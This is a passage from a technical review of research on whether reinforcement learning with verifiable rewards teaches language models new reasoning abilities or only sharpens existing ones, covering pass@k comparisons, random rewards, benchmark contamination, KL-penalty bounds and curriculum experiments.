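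A lucky guess will almost never pass a full set of unit tests, so guessing can't explain Yue and colleagues' finding that starting models caught up with trained ones on programming too. But Wen and colleagues found the opposite with other models. AceReason-Nemotron-7B stayed ahead of its distilled starting model on most of six versions of LiveCodeBench, with up to 1,024 attempts. Skywork-OR1-7B, trained from the same starting model, also stayed ahead, though at large k the two differed only on medium and hard problems. In mathematics, however, a related model trained from that same starting model had no clear lead at large k, even on the stricter count that checks the reasoning. Checking the reasoning changes the conclusion for one pair of models on two exams, but it doesn't settle the question for mathematics in general or resolve the conflicting results on programming.

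Wen and colleagues also explain why a reward that checks only the answer could improve the reasoning. Let α be the chance that sound reasoning ends in the right answer, β the same chance for unsound reasoning, and p the share of attempts that reason soundly. In a large group, the average GRPO advantage is

sound reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

unsound reasoning: −p(α − β) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With α = 0.9, β = 0.1 and p = 0.2, these come to about +1.46 and −0.36, so training favors sound reasoning although the reward never examines it. If a faulty shortcut gives the right answer more often than careful work does, β exceeds α and training favors the shortcut.

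In practice the correction is incomplete. After 400 training steps, on questions the model almost always answered correctly, the judge approved the reasoning in only about 70 percent of correct answers (the median across questions). *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a wider range of puzzles. On some, such as advanced geometry, training produced intermediate calculations that were easier to check and that the model used to reach its answer, but rewarding only the answer doesn't ensure this.

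GRPO can't reinforce sound reasoning that never appears, so the argument also requires p to be above zero and therefore describes a form of sharpening.

### When a model repeats itself

A trained model's attempts at a problem tend to resemble one another, and many people object that this alone could make it lose at large k, even if it has learned something. This objection is easy to misstate, because attempts are drawn independently and pass@k on a single problem therefore depends only on the success rate. Two models that succeed equally often get the same score, even if one's successes are all identical and the other's are all different.

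Similarity matters because a model that uses the same approach every time it attempts a problem tends to succeed nearly always or almost never, which produces a crossover. This pattern shows what the model tends to do under one set of sampling conditions, but not what it could do with a different prompt, a hint or other settings. Suppose training teaches a model a method that solves five new problems, but the model also stops trying second approaches and loses ten old ones. Its coverage falls by five even though it has learned something new.

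One reply is that variety is useful in itself, because someone who runs a model 200 times and tests every result is worse off when coverage falls, whatever the cause. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* sorts problems by how often the base model solves them, because a model can only lose coverage that it had. This keeps losses on problems the base model occasionally solved from hiding gains on problems that were out of its reach. The loss may also be avoidable. Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pass@1*, link it to the choice of training problems and propose changing those problems during training.

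Raising the temperature is the obvious way to test whether a model has merely become repetitive. Yue and colleagues raised it until the trained model's entropy matched the base model's, and the trained model still fell behind. This result is hard to interpret because a necessary step can remain rare even at a higher temperature. Sampling at temperature T raises the odds of each token to the power 1/T. Suppose a solution depends on one step to which the trained model gives a probability of 0.001 at temperature 1. The model takes that step about once in 100,000 attempts at 0.6, the setting Yue and colleagues normally used, and about once in 2,150 at 0.9.

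The higher temperature also makes mistakes more likely everywhere else. If the model has a 1 percent chance of making a mistake at each of 100 places in the rest of the solution at temperature 1, it makes no mistakes at those places 95 percent of the time at 0.6 but only 55 percent at 0.9. If coverage returns when the temperature rises, the trained model still had the ability. Otherwise, the ability may be gone, or training may have suppressed it at a few decisive steps.

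Yang's test with the openings of correct solutions is more informative, because it bypassed the early choices and the trained model still usually failed.

### Random rewards, prompts and leaked problems

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness, including one assigned at random. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose almost as much as with real rewards. The last column gives rough corrections from a summary of the paper by the chip company Graphcore, which worked from slightly different early figures.

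| What earned the reward | Reported gain (points) | Graphcore's corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 | about 15 |
| Agreement with the model's own most common answer | 27.1 | – |
| An incorrect answer | 24.1 | about 10 |
| Nothing (random) | 21.4 | about 5 |
| Answer in the required format | 13.8 | about 0 |

Other model families responded differently. Random rewards lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 6.4 points, and OLMo2 models, from the Allen Institute for AI, improved little or got worse. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) notes that even Qwen's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025.

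A random reward carries no information about mathematics, so any real improvement must have drawn on something the model already had, which makes this an unusually clear case of sharpening. It is also a reason for caution about the rest of the evidence, much of which comes from Qwen models, because a gain on MATH-500 doesn't show that the reward taught the model anything.

*Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect to a bias in GRPO, which uses *clipping* to limit how far a token's probability can move in one update. Under random rewards, the updates average out to nothing while the probability stays within about 20 percent of its old value, but push it back when it leaves that band. A token with probability 0.5 can leave the band on either side, at 0.4 or 0.6. A token with probability 0.85 can leave only at the lower edge, because the upper edge would be 1.02, so it can only be pushed up.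 Random rewards therefore strengthen what the model already strongly prefers. Training raised the share of solutions that Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote as Python code, which it never ran, from 65 percent to above 90 percent, and this model's code-like solutions are more often correct than its others.

Some of the reported gain may only reflect a starting score lowered by a poor prompt. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen's official chat template, the standard wrapping for a user's question, sharply lowers the accuracy of the Qwen base models. Much of the apparent gain from training only brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B back to its accuracy without the template. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao's group found a prompt that raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt, without any training. Graphcore's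 estimates subtract about 15 points for this reason. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu suggest a sensible minimum standard, which is that the trained model should at least beat the starting model when the starting model's prompt includes a few worked examples.

A bad prompt can also greatly reduce a base model's pass@1, but it should reduce coverage much less, because a few of several hundred attempts will usually have the right format. The trained model then seems to gain a lot at k = 1 and little at large k, which looks like sharpening. For agents, the harness of prompts, tool interfaces and parsing code can put a base model at an even greater disadvantage.

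Wu, Zhang and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards mainly to *contamination*, the presence of test problems in the pretraining data. They gave models the opening of a problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest of a MATH-500 problem about powers of 2 from the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is" and then solved it. The table shows how often each model reproduced the rest of a problem word for word from its first 60 percent.

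| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6 percent of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4 percent for Llama. This is strong evidence that Qwen had seen many of these problems.

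Wu, Zhang and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions with 5 or 10 steps to test the effect of rewards on problems that could not have leaked. They trained on 700 of each kind and tested on 300 more, giving partial credit for answers close to the correct value. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the starting model. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains or none, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. But the experiment doesn't isolate contamination as the cause of the different results on MATH-500, because habits that help with competition problems, such as writing code-like solutions, may not help with long arithmetic.

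Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Checking the Checkers* reports that one later study found the clipping bias too small to matter and that random rewards improved some models outside the Qwen family. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained different checkpoints on identical responses with identical random rewards, and the checkpoints changed by different amounts. When OLMo-2 was trained on strings of random tokens, the outcome depended strongly on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a math problem. The starting model and the prompt can therefore affect the result even when rewards are random.

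For the crossover debate, contamination matters most on MATH-500, AMC and AIME 2024. If a base model has memorized a problem, it may recall the answer when given many attempts, which leaves training little to add. But the largest gap that Yue and colleagues highlighted, 9 points in the base model's favor, was on Minerva, where smaller Qwen models could complete the text of almost no problems. Contamination is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

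### A few problems can decide the result

Each AIME24 problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, so the 13-point gap between Qwen2.5-7B and its trained version comes from four problems. If the two models had equal coverage, any problem that only one of them solved would be equally likely to have been solved by either. The same model would then solve all four one time in eight, so the gap is weak evidence of a difference. On MATH500, the base model alone solved 18 problems and the trained model alone solved 5, a split so uneven that it would happen by chance only about 1 percent of the time.

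The far end of a curve is especially fragile because of how researchers compute it. Yue and colleagues drew exactly as many attempts per problem as the largest k they plotted. At that k, a problem solved once in 1,024 attempts counts as much as one solved every time. At k = 512, it counts half as much.

A count of zero is also less conclusive than it seems. If a model's true success rate is p, it fails 64 times in a row with probability (1 − p)^64. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

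p = 1 − 0.05^(1/64) ≈ 0.046

The 4.6 percent limit on the success rate mentioned earlier comes from seeing no successes in 64 attempts. A model with that success rate would almost certainly solve the problem at least once in another 64 attempts. With no successes in 1,024 attempts, the limit drops to about 0.3 percent.

Random variation matters most when researchers count "newly solved" problems. A model with a 1 percent success rate on a problem has a 53 percent chance of failing 64 attempts in a row. If the same model were run twice on twenty such problems, with 64 attempts at each problem per run, the results would differ on ten problems on average. About five would look like gains from training and five like losses, even though the model hadn't changed.

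Giving both models more attempts on the disputed problems would help. Extra attempts for the starting model alone can show that some apparent gains were due to chance, but can't show which apparent losses were. The size of each change also matters. A rise from 0 to 1 success in 64 attempts is almost no evidence that training did anything, while a rise from 0 to 40 shows a large change in the model, even if the starting model would have solved the problem with enough attempts.

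## What can the training update reach from where the model starts?

How far training can raise a very low success rate depends on what the training update learns from.

RLVR is usually *on-policy*, meaning that the model learns from attempts it has just made itself. In REINFORCE, the simple algorithm on which PPO and GRPO build, the update for a problem x is the average over the sampled attempts y of

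r(x, y) × ∇ log π(y | x)

The second factor is the direction to move the weights to make y more likely. A solution the model never samples has no term in this average, however good it is.

### When a group carries no signal

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all eight attempts in a group fail with probability (1 − p)^8. When they all fail, the problem gives GRPO no learning signal.

| Success rate per attempt | All 8 attempts fail | All 64 attempts fail | Average number of groups of 8 until one contains a success |
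|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66% | 4% | 3 |
| 0.1% | 99.2% | 94% | 125 |
| 1 in a million | 99.9992% | 99.994% | 125,000 |

A group in which every attempt succeeds also gives GRPO no training signal. With eight attempts per group and a success rate of 95 percent, this happens 66 percent of the time, so GRPO gets the most signal from problems that the model solves about half the time.

Training visits each problem many times, which makes the model more likely to find moderately rare successes. With 58 visits and eight attempts per visit, a model that succeeds on 0.1 percent of attempts has a 37 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If it succeeds on one attempt in a million, the chance is about 0.05 percent.

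One remedy is to train the model on solutions from outside. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, find the problems that a model rarely or never solves in 256 attempts. In each round, they train the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 of these problems and then run ordinary GRPO. Average pass@256 ended 9.8 points above that of the base models, but 0.5 points below it when GRPO ran without the teacher. The teacher supplied the missing solutions, so this gain doesn't show what a model can reach from its own attempts.

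### What ideal reweighting could achieve

Suppose that training could find every correct response, however rare. The KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from its starting probabilities, would then set the limit. Training would choose the distribution π that maximizes

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / q(y))

where q is the starting model and β is the strength of the penalty. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the calculation needs a Lagrange multiplier λ. Setting the derivative for each response to zero gives

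r(y) − β log(π(y) / q(y)) − β − λ = 0

and solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = q(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

The solution multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(reward / β), then divides by Z so that the total is 1. With a reward of 1 or 0, correct responses get the factor e^(1/β) and incorrect ones get a factor of 1. A starting success rate p therefore becomes

p × e^(1/β) / (1 − p + p × e^(1/β))

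With β = 0.1, the factor is e^10, or about 22,000. A success rate of one in a thousand becomes about 96 percent. At that starting rate, the model would usually have scored zero in an ordinary 64-attempt evaluation, so pure reweighting would look like discovery. But a success rate of one in a million becomes only about 2 percent, and one in a billion becomes about 0.002 percent.

Reweighting alone could explain a large gain that Wu and colleagues report on one family of graph-coloring puzzles. The starting model solved almost none of the puzzles on a single attempt but 90 percent within 4,096 attempts. After a long training run, the model solved 88 percent on the first attempt.

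The limit depends heavily on β. Halving β to 0.05 squares the factor, which raises a starting probability of one in a million to 99.8 percent. Without the penalty, the ideal solution puts all its probability on correct responses, as long as their starting probability wasn't zero. Many RLVR runs omit the penalty, so the formula sets no useful limit for them, and the practical obstacle is finding a correct response to reinforce.

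The formula also shows that ideal reweighting can't cause the crossover, because it never lowers the success rate on any problem and so never lowers pass@k at any k. The losses of coverage that many researchers have measured must therefore come from differences between real training and the ideal, such as learning from small samples and using the same model weights for every problem.

### The support argument

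The best-known theoretical case that RLVR can't discover new solutions comes from the first version of *The Invisible Leash*, which Wu and colleagues released in July 2025. Its subtitle was "Why RLVR May Not Escape Its Origin". In a later version, "May Not" became "May or May Not".

Their main theorem is that the trained model's support lies inside the starting model's. The two models are identical before training. If the current model gives a correct response zero probability, it never samples that response, so the response contributes nothing to the update and its probability stays at zero. The same reasoning applies at every later step. It follows that, as the number of attempts grows without limit, the trained model's pass@k can't exceed the starting model's.

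The theorem depends on some responses having a probability of exactly zero, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this is rare in softmax models. Without such zeros, pass@k approaches 1 for both models as k grows, so the corollary has no practical consequence.

The proof also assumes that a response's probability can rise only if the model samples that response. In a neural network, however, an update from one response changes weights that also affect the probabilities of many others. Training can therefore make a response more likely without sampling it, even if a sampling cutoff had reduced its probability to zero. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 0.96 and another 0.04, and the sampler keeps the smallest set of tokens that holds 95 percent of the probability. The sampler never picks the second token. If training on other problems lowers the first token's probability to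 0.94, the set expands to include the second token, and the sampler can pick it.

Wu and colleagues therefore add a second theorem that doesn't need zeros. It concerns a response whose starting probability is at most τ, in a model whose KL divergence from the starting model is at most δ. If the model explores only by sampling from itself, one further reweighting step leaves the response with a probability of at most

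e^(1/β) × (τ + √(2δ))

Wu and colleagues, whose β is 1/β here, conclude that rare responses stay negligible under typical settings, but the bound supports this only when the penalty is strong. With τ = 0.0001 and β = 0.1, the bound is 2.2 even if the model has not moved at all, which rules nothing out because no probability exceeds 1. With β = 1 and δ = 0.01, it still allows a probability of 0.38.

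The first version also claims that every RLVR update lowers the entropy of the model's responses. The later version gives a counterexample. If a model gives a wrong answer 90 percent of the time and the right one 10 percent, reweighting can bring both to 50 percent, raising the entropy from 0.33 to 0.69.

The measurements are more persuasive than the theorems. Wu and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR by counting the problems each version solved at least once. The two 14-billion-parameter models had up to 4,096 attempts at each mathematics problem and up to 1,024 at each problem in other tasks. The OLMo model was tested only on mathematics, with 256 attempts per problem.

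| Trained model | Solved before and after | Only after | Only before | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Losses exceed gains in every row, although only the Nemotron difference is large enough to be hard to attribute to chance. Wu and colleagues also followed a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model through 300 steps of training. On 675 olympiad problems, it had gained 13 and lost 22 after 30 steps, and had gained 5 and lost 61 after 300 steps.

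These counts can't test the support theorem, because a model that fails a problem 4,096 times may still have a nonzero chance of solving it. They do show that common training recipes helped the larger models solve very few additional problems, and that longer training can worsen the balance between problems gained and lost.

### The cost of finding a rare success

More recent theory concerns how much work it takes to find a solution, rather than whether the solution has zero probability. The central quantity is *response coverage*, the probability that the starting model gives to the best responses. (Elsewhere in the debate, coverage means the share of tasks solved.) *The Coverage Principle* (2025) describes response coverage as necessary and sufficient for reinforcement learning, or for picking the best of many samples, to succeed.

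*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) proves a lower bound on the number of samples needed by an algorithm that can only draw samples from the model. The bound depends on the largest factor by which the best policy under a given KL penalty raises the probability of any response. In the worst case, the algorithm must draw roughly that many samples, or e^(R/β) if that is smaller, where R is the maximum reward. This holds whatever the training objective. In the earlier example, the best policy raises the probability of a correct response from one in a thousand to 96 percent, a factor of about 960, so the search takes on the order of a thousand samples.

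But the number of responses that need scoring need not grow in the same way. An algorithm that chooses informative responses can learn from relatively few scores even when the starting model's response coverage is poor. Poor coverage therefore increases the computation needed for the search more than the feedback needed. This matters most when scoring is expensive, as with a long laboratory test or a human judge.

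In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) reach a harsher conclusion for problems where the starting model does no better than random. The number of scored attempts needed grows roughly as 1/α, where α is the probability that the model gives the correct response. For a response of N tokens with k choices for each, a random model has α = 1/k^N. In the worst case, any algorithm that scores only finished responses needs a number of attempts that grows exponentially with N, on the order of 10^20 for 20 tokens with 10 choices each.

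If the response is checked after every token, the work required instead grows roughly as N × k, or 200 in the same example, because the model can fix each token before going on to the next. Foster and colleagues find a similar benefit from exploring one step at a time, under additional assumptions.

Both papers prove their results for simplified models in which training adjusts a single set of weights on top of fixed features, which corresponds to training only the last layer of a network. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also assume that each problem has exactly one correct response, while a real mathematics problem has an enormous number of acceptable solutions. Pretrained models are far better than random at choosing the next token. Most training runs are therefore much easier than the worst case, but the worst case shows why a verifier alone doesn't make every problem learnable.

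Good coverage of responses at the start doesn't guarantee quick learning either, because training can destroy that coverage. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, construct a case in which the starting model gives the best response a probability of at least one in six. REINFORCE then makes that response exponentially rare while the average reward keeps rising, and needs exponentially many steps to recover. This happens even with perfect gradients and a KL penalty.

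Suppose the best response earns a reward of 1 and has probability 1/6, the second-best earns 0.9 and has probability 2/3, and a useless one earns 0 and has probability 1/6. The average reward is 0.77, so both good responses score above it. But the model produces the second-best response four times as often as the best one, so training strengthens it faster and the best response starts to lose probability.

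On a single problem with pass-or-fail rewards and no penalty, the average reward is the success rate, so raising one raises the other. But when a model trains on many problems with shared weights, the average reward can rise while success on some problems falls.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues prove that *reference resets* can prevent the collapse. The trainer periodically replaces the starting model in the KL penalty with the current model, so that each stage makes only a limited change. In the ideal formula, one stage with β = 0.1 raises a success rate from one in a million to 2 percent, and a second stage raises it to 99.8 percent. The final model can therefore end up far from the original, even though the penalty keeps each stage close to the previous one.

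### How success on easy tasks changes hard ones

The calculations so far mostly treat a hard problem as if the model had to solve it by its own luck. But a language model uses the same weights for every problem. If g_easy and g_hard are the directions in which to move the weights to raise success on an easy and a hard task, a small step of size η on the easy task changes expected success on the hard one by approximately

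η × (g_easy · g_hard)

When the two directions partly agree, their dot product is positive, and success on the hard task rises even though no attempt at it has earned a reward. When the dot product is negative, success falls. This is one way training can make a model fail at problems it used to solve.

Suppose a model solves an easy task half the time and a hard one once in 10,000 attempts. Training on the easy task raises its success rate to 99.3 percent, which multiplies the odds of success by about 148. If the odds on the hard task rise by the same factor, its success rate becomes about 1.5 percent. The chance that a group of eight attempts at the hard task contains a success then rises from 0.08 percent to 11 percent, and GRPO can start to reinforce those successes directly.

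Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, produced this effect in a small experiment. They gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct a list of connections in a star-shaped graph and asked for the path from the center to a particular endpoint. When they trained the model only on hard graphs, which had ten branches of ten nodes each, it never earned a reward and learned nothing.

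Three methods designed for sparse rewards also failed. Two of them credit each step by checking whether continuations succeed more often after it than before it. When no continuation succeeds, every step gets zero credit, so these two methods provide no more training signal than the original reward.

Prakash and Buvanesh then mixed in an equal number of easier graphs with five branches of five nodes, without changing the algorithm, and the model learned to solve the hard graphs. They also trained another model only on the easier graphs, and it reached about 65 percent accuracy on the hard ones, although it had never received a reward for them. This result is the clearest evidence for the role of shared weights.

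Only some easier tasks help the model learn harder ones. When the easier graphs had only two branches, the model learned to check two branches and stop. When the paths had only two nodes, it learned to look up a single connection. Neither habit solves the hard graphs. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that training on one intermediate family of puzzles transferred to a harder family, while training on another of similar difficulty did not.

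Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, explain mathematically when such transfer can work. Their simplified transformer can already carry out each step of a task but has to learn which step to apply next. It can learn short chains of steps when rewarded only for the final answer. If it starts with only long chains, the gradient is exponentially small and training stalls.

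Training on a mixture of lengths can remove this barrier, because the model starts earning rewards on each new length while it is still improving on the one before. Huang, Wen and colleagues prove that the number of training steps then grows only polynomially, as long as the ratio between successive lengths is not too large. Large gaps between lengths cause long plateaus followed by sudden jumps. A flat reward curve can therefore mean either that a task is out of reach or that the model has not yet learned enough from easier tasks to start earning rewards on it.

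Given this reply, the support argument doesn't justify the strongest conclusion people draw from it, that on-policy training can't make a task solvable if the starting model fails it over thousands of attempts. The starting model still matters, because it must earn rewards on some tasks in the mixture from the beginning, and what it learns from them must carry over to the harder ones. In the theory of Huang, Wen and colleagues, the starting model also already has the individual steps, and training teaches it to combine them.

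If practice on other tasks doesn't help with a hard task, and the model's success rate on it stays at one in a million, training will still need about a million attempts to find the first success. Predicting whether training can succeed on a hard task therefore requires knowing the starting model's success rate on that task and which easier tasks it will practice.

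## Do longer training and staged tasks make unsolved problems solvable?

Many of the runs that showed the crossover were short and covered a narrow range of tasks. Yue and colleagues tracked coverage during a run of 450 steps on 2,000 mathematics problems, which used slightly under a million attempts. Rare successes may need longer training to appear, or the model may first need practice on suitable easier tasks. If so, the crossover comes from the way researchers have trained these models, and better training should let a model solve problems that it couldn't solve at the start.

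### Thousands of steps on many kinds of task

Nvidia researchers made the best-known case for longer training in 2025 with ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). According to *RL Grokking Recipe*, ProRL expanded what a model could solve on two-dimensional puzzles made of letters, where the starting model did poorly.

*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), a technical report by an overlapping team, describes a long training run in detail. The team started with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model DeepSeek had already trained on solutions from R1. They trained it on about 136,000 problems: 40,000 in mathematics, 24,000 in programming, 25,000 in science, 37,000 logic puzzles of 96 kinds, and 10,000 writing instructions that a program can check, such as a required number of paragraphs. Mathematics and science answers earned a reward of 0 or 1, and programs earned the fraction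 of their tests that they passed.

Training took about 16,000 GPU-hours over eight runs, each continuing from the last. When the team extended the first run, scores on competitive programming problems fell sharply. The team then did a hard reset, which is a reference reset that also clears the optimizer's record of past updates. This was the only change in the second run, and scores rose again. Later runs also added new data, a penalty for responses that never ended, more attempts per prompt and a higher length limit, so it is harder to tell what caused their gains.

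The resets more likely helped by making an unstable optimization stable again than by lifting a ceiling on what the model could learn. The team set the penalty strength β to 0.0001, which in the ideal reweighting formula would already let training multiply the odds of a correct response by e^10,000.

Average first-attempt scores rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming, 25.1 in science and 54.8 on the logic puzzles. Part of the puzzle gain, which looks most like discovery, came from learning the answer format. Puzzle answers must appear between special tags, but the starting model kept using the box notation common in mathematics, so the checker rejected its answers even on simple arithmetic. Pass@k doesn't correct for this, because a model that formats every answer wrongly scores zero at any k, even if the answers are right. On harder puzzle categories, such as games, the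 trained model often made no meaningful progress. *Scaling Up RL* attributes this to missing skills or background knowledge.

The report gives average scores rather than coverage at large k, so we can't tell whether the starting model would have caught up. It might have on at least graph coloring puzzles, which the team used to monitor training. The starting model that Wu and colleagues tested could solve most such puzzles when given thousands of attempts.

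Longer training also eventually stops improving the model. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) took ProRLv2, a later ProRL model that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps, and continued training it with either 16 or 512 attempts per prompt.

| Continued training | Added steps | Hours | Mathematics | Programming | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
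| 16 attempts per prompt | 535 | 133.8 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 512 attempts per prompt | 134 | 122.8 | 62.85 | 53.48 | 62.82 |
| 512 attempts per prompt | 191 | 173.8 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

Larger groups catch rarer successes: at a success rate of 0.1 percent, a group of 16 contains one 1.6 percent of the time and a group of 512 about 40 percent of the time. Liu and colleagues also give a second reason. Each update shifts the probabilities of tokens that the model didn't sample, sometimes in the wrong direction. For a token with probability p, the expected size of this side effect depends on

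p² × (1 − p)^N

where N is the number of attempts. For a token with probability 1 percent, going from 16 to 512 attempts makes this term about 150 times smaller. For a token with probability 0.01 percent it shrinks by only 5 percent, because 512 attempts will usually miss that token too.

Liu and colleagues conclude that some apparent limits of RLVR come from too little exploration. In their experiments, the average score rose after the plateau, but only by one or two points, and on some benchmarks neither setting helped consistently. These results don't show that the model began to solve problems it had previously failed in hundreds of attempts.

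### From no successes to nearly all

*RL Grokking Recipe* provides much stronger evidence because it introduces its own tasks and studies one that the starting model never solved. Its benchmark, DELTA, includes puzzles adapted from Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game about building factories that sort robots. Each robot carries a tape of colored squares. The model has to write a program, in a small language invented for the benchmark, that accepts some robots and rejects the rest.

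The language has two main parts: pullers, which remove the first color on the tape and send the robot along a path that depends on that color, and painters, which add a color at the end. Suppose the factory should accept any tape with a red square followed by a blue one. Puller A sends the robot to puller B on red and back to A on blue. Puller B accepts the robot on blue and sends it back to B on red. If the tape runs out first, the factory rejects the robot. In the HAS family of puzzles, the pattern might be green, green, red, blue, blue. One type of puller recognizes only red and blue and another only yellow and green, so the program must chain them and track how much of the pattern it has found.

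Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the HAS test puzzles in 128 attempts each. The researchers then trained it on 742 other HAS puzzles in three ways:

1. *All-or-nothing reward.* Ordinary GRPO gave a reward only to programs that passed every test. The model found no successes to learn from and made no progress.
2. *Partial credit.* The reward was the share of tests passed. The model improved for about 100 steps and then leveled off, still writing a fully correct program in fewer than 0.01 percent of attempts.
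3. *Partial credit, then all-or-nothing.* Starting from the model trained with partial credit, the researchers switched back to the strict reward. The success rate stayed below 1 percent for about 450 more steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100 percent.

Partial credit helped the model find its first full solutions, but it was a poor final goal because it also rewarded programs that don't solve the task. For example, a factory that accepts every robot earns credit on every test in which accepting is correct. The strict reward gives credit only for passing all the tests, so this factory would earn nothing, but the model can't learn from that reward until some of its attempts fully succeed.

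The model probably solved more puzzles during the long plateau than it appears to have. Each step used 48 puzzles with 16 attempts at each, so 450 steps produced about 346,000 attempts. Even at a success rate of 0.01 percent, about 35 would succeed. If the rate rose from 0.01 to 0.5 percent, successes would become fifty times as common, but the change would barely be visible on a graph that runs to 100 percent. The authors call the jump *grokking*, a term for networks that first memorize their training examples and much later begin to generalize. The comparison is loose because here the training score itself stayed low until the jump.

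Outside information can't easily explain this result. The partial-credit reward used the same tests as the strict one and revealed no solutions, so the model learned only from programs it had written itself.

The unfamiliar language probably explains some of the initial failures. The authors argue that the puzzles need reasoning unlike ordinary programming, but they also note that the logic resembles building a finite-state automaton, a standard idea in computer science. The model may well have known the idea but been unable to apply it in this language. If so, it learned to combine familiar parts in a new way, which is a more substantial change than learning where to put the answer.

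The starting model might have succeeded a few times with more attempts. It failed all 12,800 attempts (128 at each of 100 test puzzles), which puts its average success rate below about 1 in 4,300 with 95 percent confidence, so a rate of 1 in 10,000 remains possible. Still, training took the model from a rate this low to almost certain success, which makes this one of the clearest cases of expansion in the sense of feasible reach.

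The same pattern of a plateau and a jump appeared with Nemotron-14B, a larger model from a different developer, and with other tasks. However, the recipe failed on PREPEND, a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, where partial credit produced a modest early gain but no complete solutions.

Easier puzzles could replace partial credit only when they needed methods similar to those for the target puzzles. Training on the intermediate family REGEX, in which the model matches patterns of colors as it does in HAS, prepared it for HAS, but training on COMPR, in which it reads the colors as a binary number and compares it with a threshold, did not. A trainer may not know in advance which intermediate task will help, or whether a suitable one exists.

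Reusing the model's past successes made the jump come earlier but slowed later learning. Showing the model which tests a program had failed also made the jump come earlier, but made training less stable. Even with this feedback, the model often repeated its original mistake.

### How far the learned skill transfers

A model that solves one family of puzzles may have learned only a narrow trick. To test this, *RL Grokking Recipe* uses another set of tasks, in which the model writes a program that simulates balls bouncing inside polygons and reports where a ball is at a given time. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 6,000 basic problems from six families, such as rotating containers, moving containers and gravity. After about 200 steps, its success rate on these problems jumped to around 70 percent.

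| Test problems | Success rate after training |
|---|---|
| Same difficulty as in training | 70–85% |
| Easy (one level harder) | 50–75% |
| Medium | 15–50% |
| Hard | below 10% |
| Two trained features combined | 60–70% |
| Special starting positions that make the motion repeat | near 0% |

After practicing problems with moving containers and problems with gravity separately, the model could simulate both together, which it had almost never managed before training. Transfer to combined problems was much weaker on *OMEGA*, the earlier set of mathematics problems. *RL Grokking Recipe* suggests that skills are easier to combine in code, because a program can often merge two working pieces, while a mathematics problem may require a new line of reasoning to connect the skills.

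The authors interpret the failure on repeating motion as an inability to invent a qualitatively new approach, but it could also have come from errors in the model's simulators that the other tests missed. A correct general simulator would handle repeating motion without a special method.

### Solutions borrowed from a teacher

Partial credit is harder to give in mathematics because a checker usually evaluates only the final answer. Cai and colleagues used their teacher's solutions instead.

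In each of three rounds, the teacher solved 20 to 43 problems that the model had needed more than 32 attempts to solve or had failed to solve in 256. Each solution included a check halfway through and a brief look at an alternative method. For the GRPO stage that followed, the researchers chose a range of problems with enough solvable ones to provide a signal.

Cai and colleagues tested the method on five models, using a test set of 560 problems. Across all five, the number of problems unsolved within 256 attempts fell from 538 to 350. The trained models solved 226 problems that their starting models had missed, and failed 38 that their starting models had solved.

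A few dozen worked solutions seem too few to teach the answers to hundreds of test problems, so the models must have generalized from them. But Cai and colleagues did not report results for a model trained on the teacher's solutions without reinforcement learning, so the solutions alone might have produced much of the gain, as distillation did in the experiments by Yue and colleagues.

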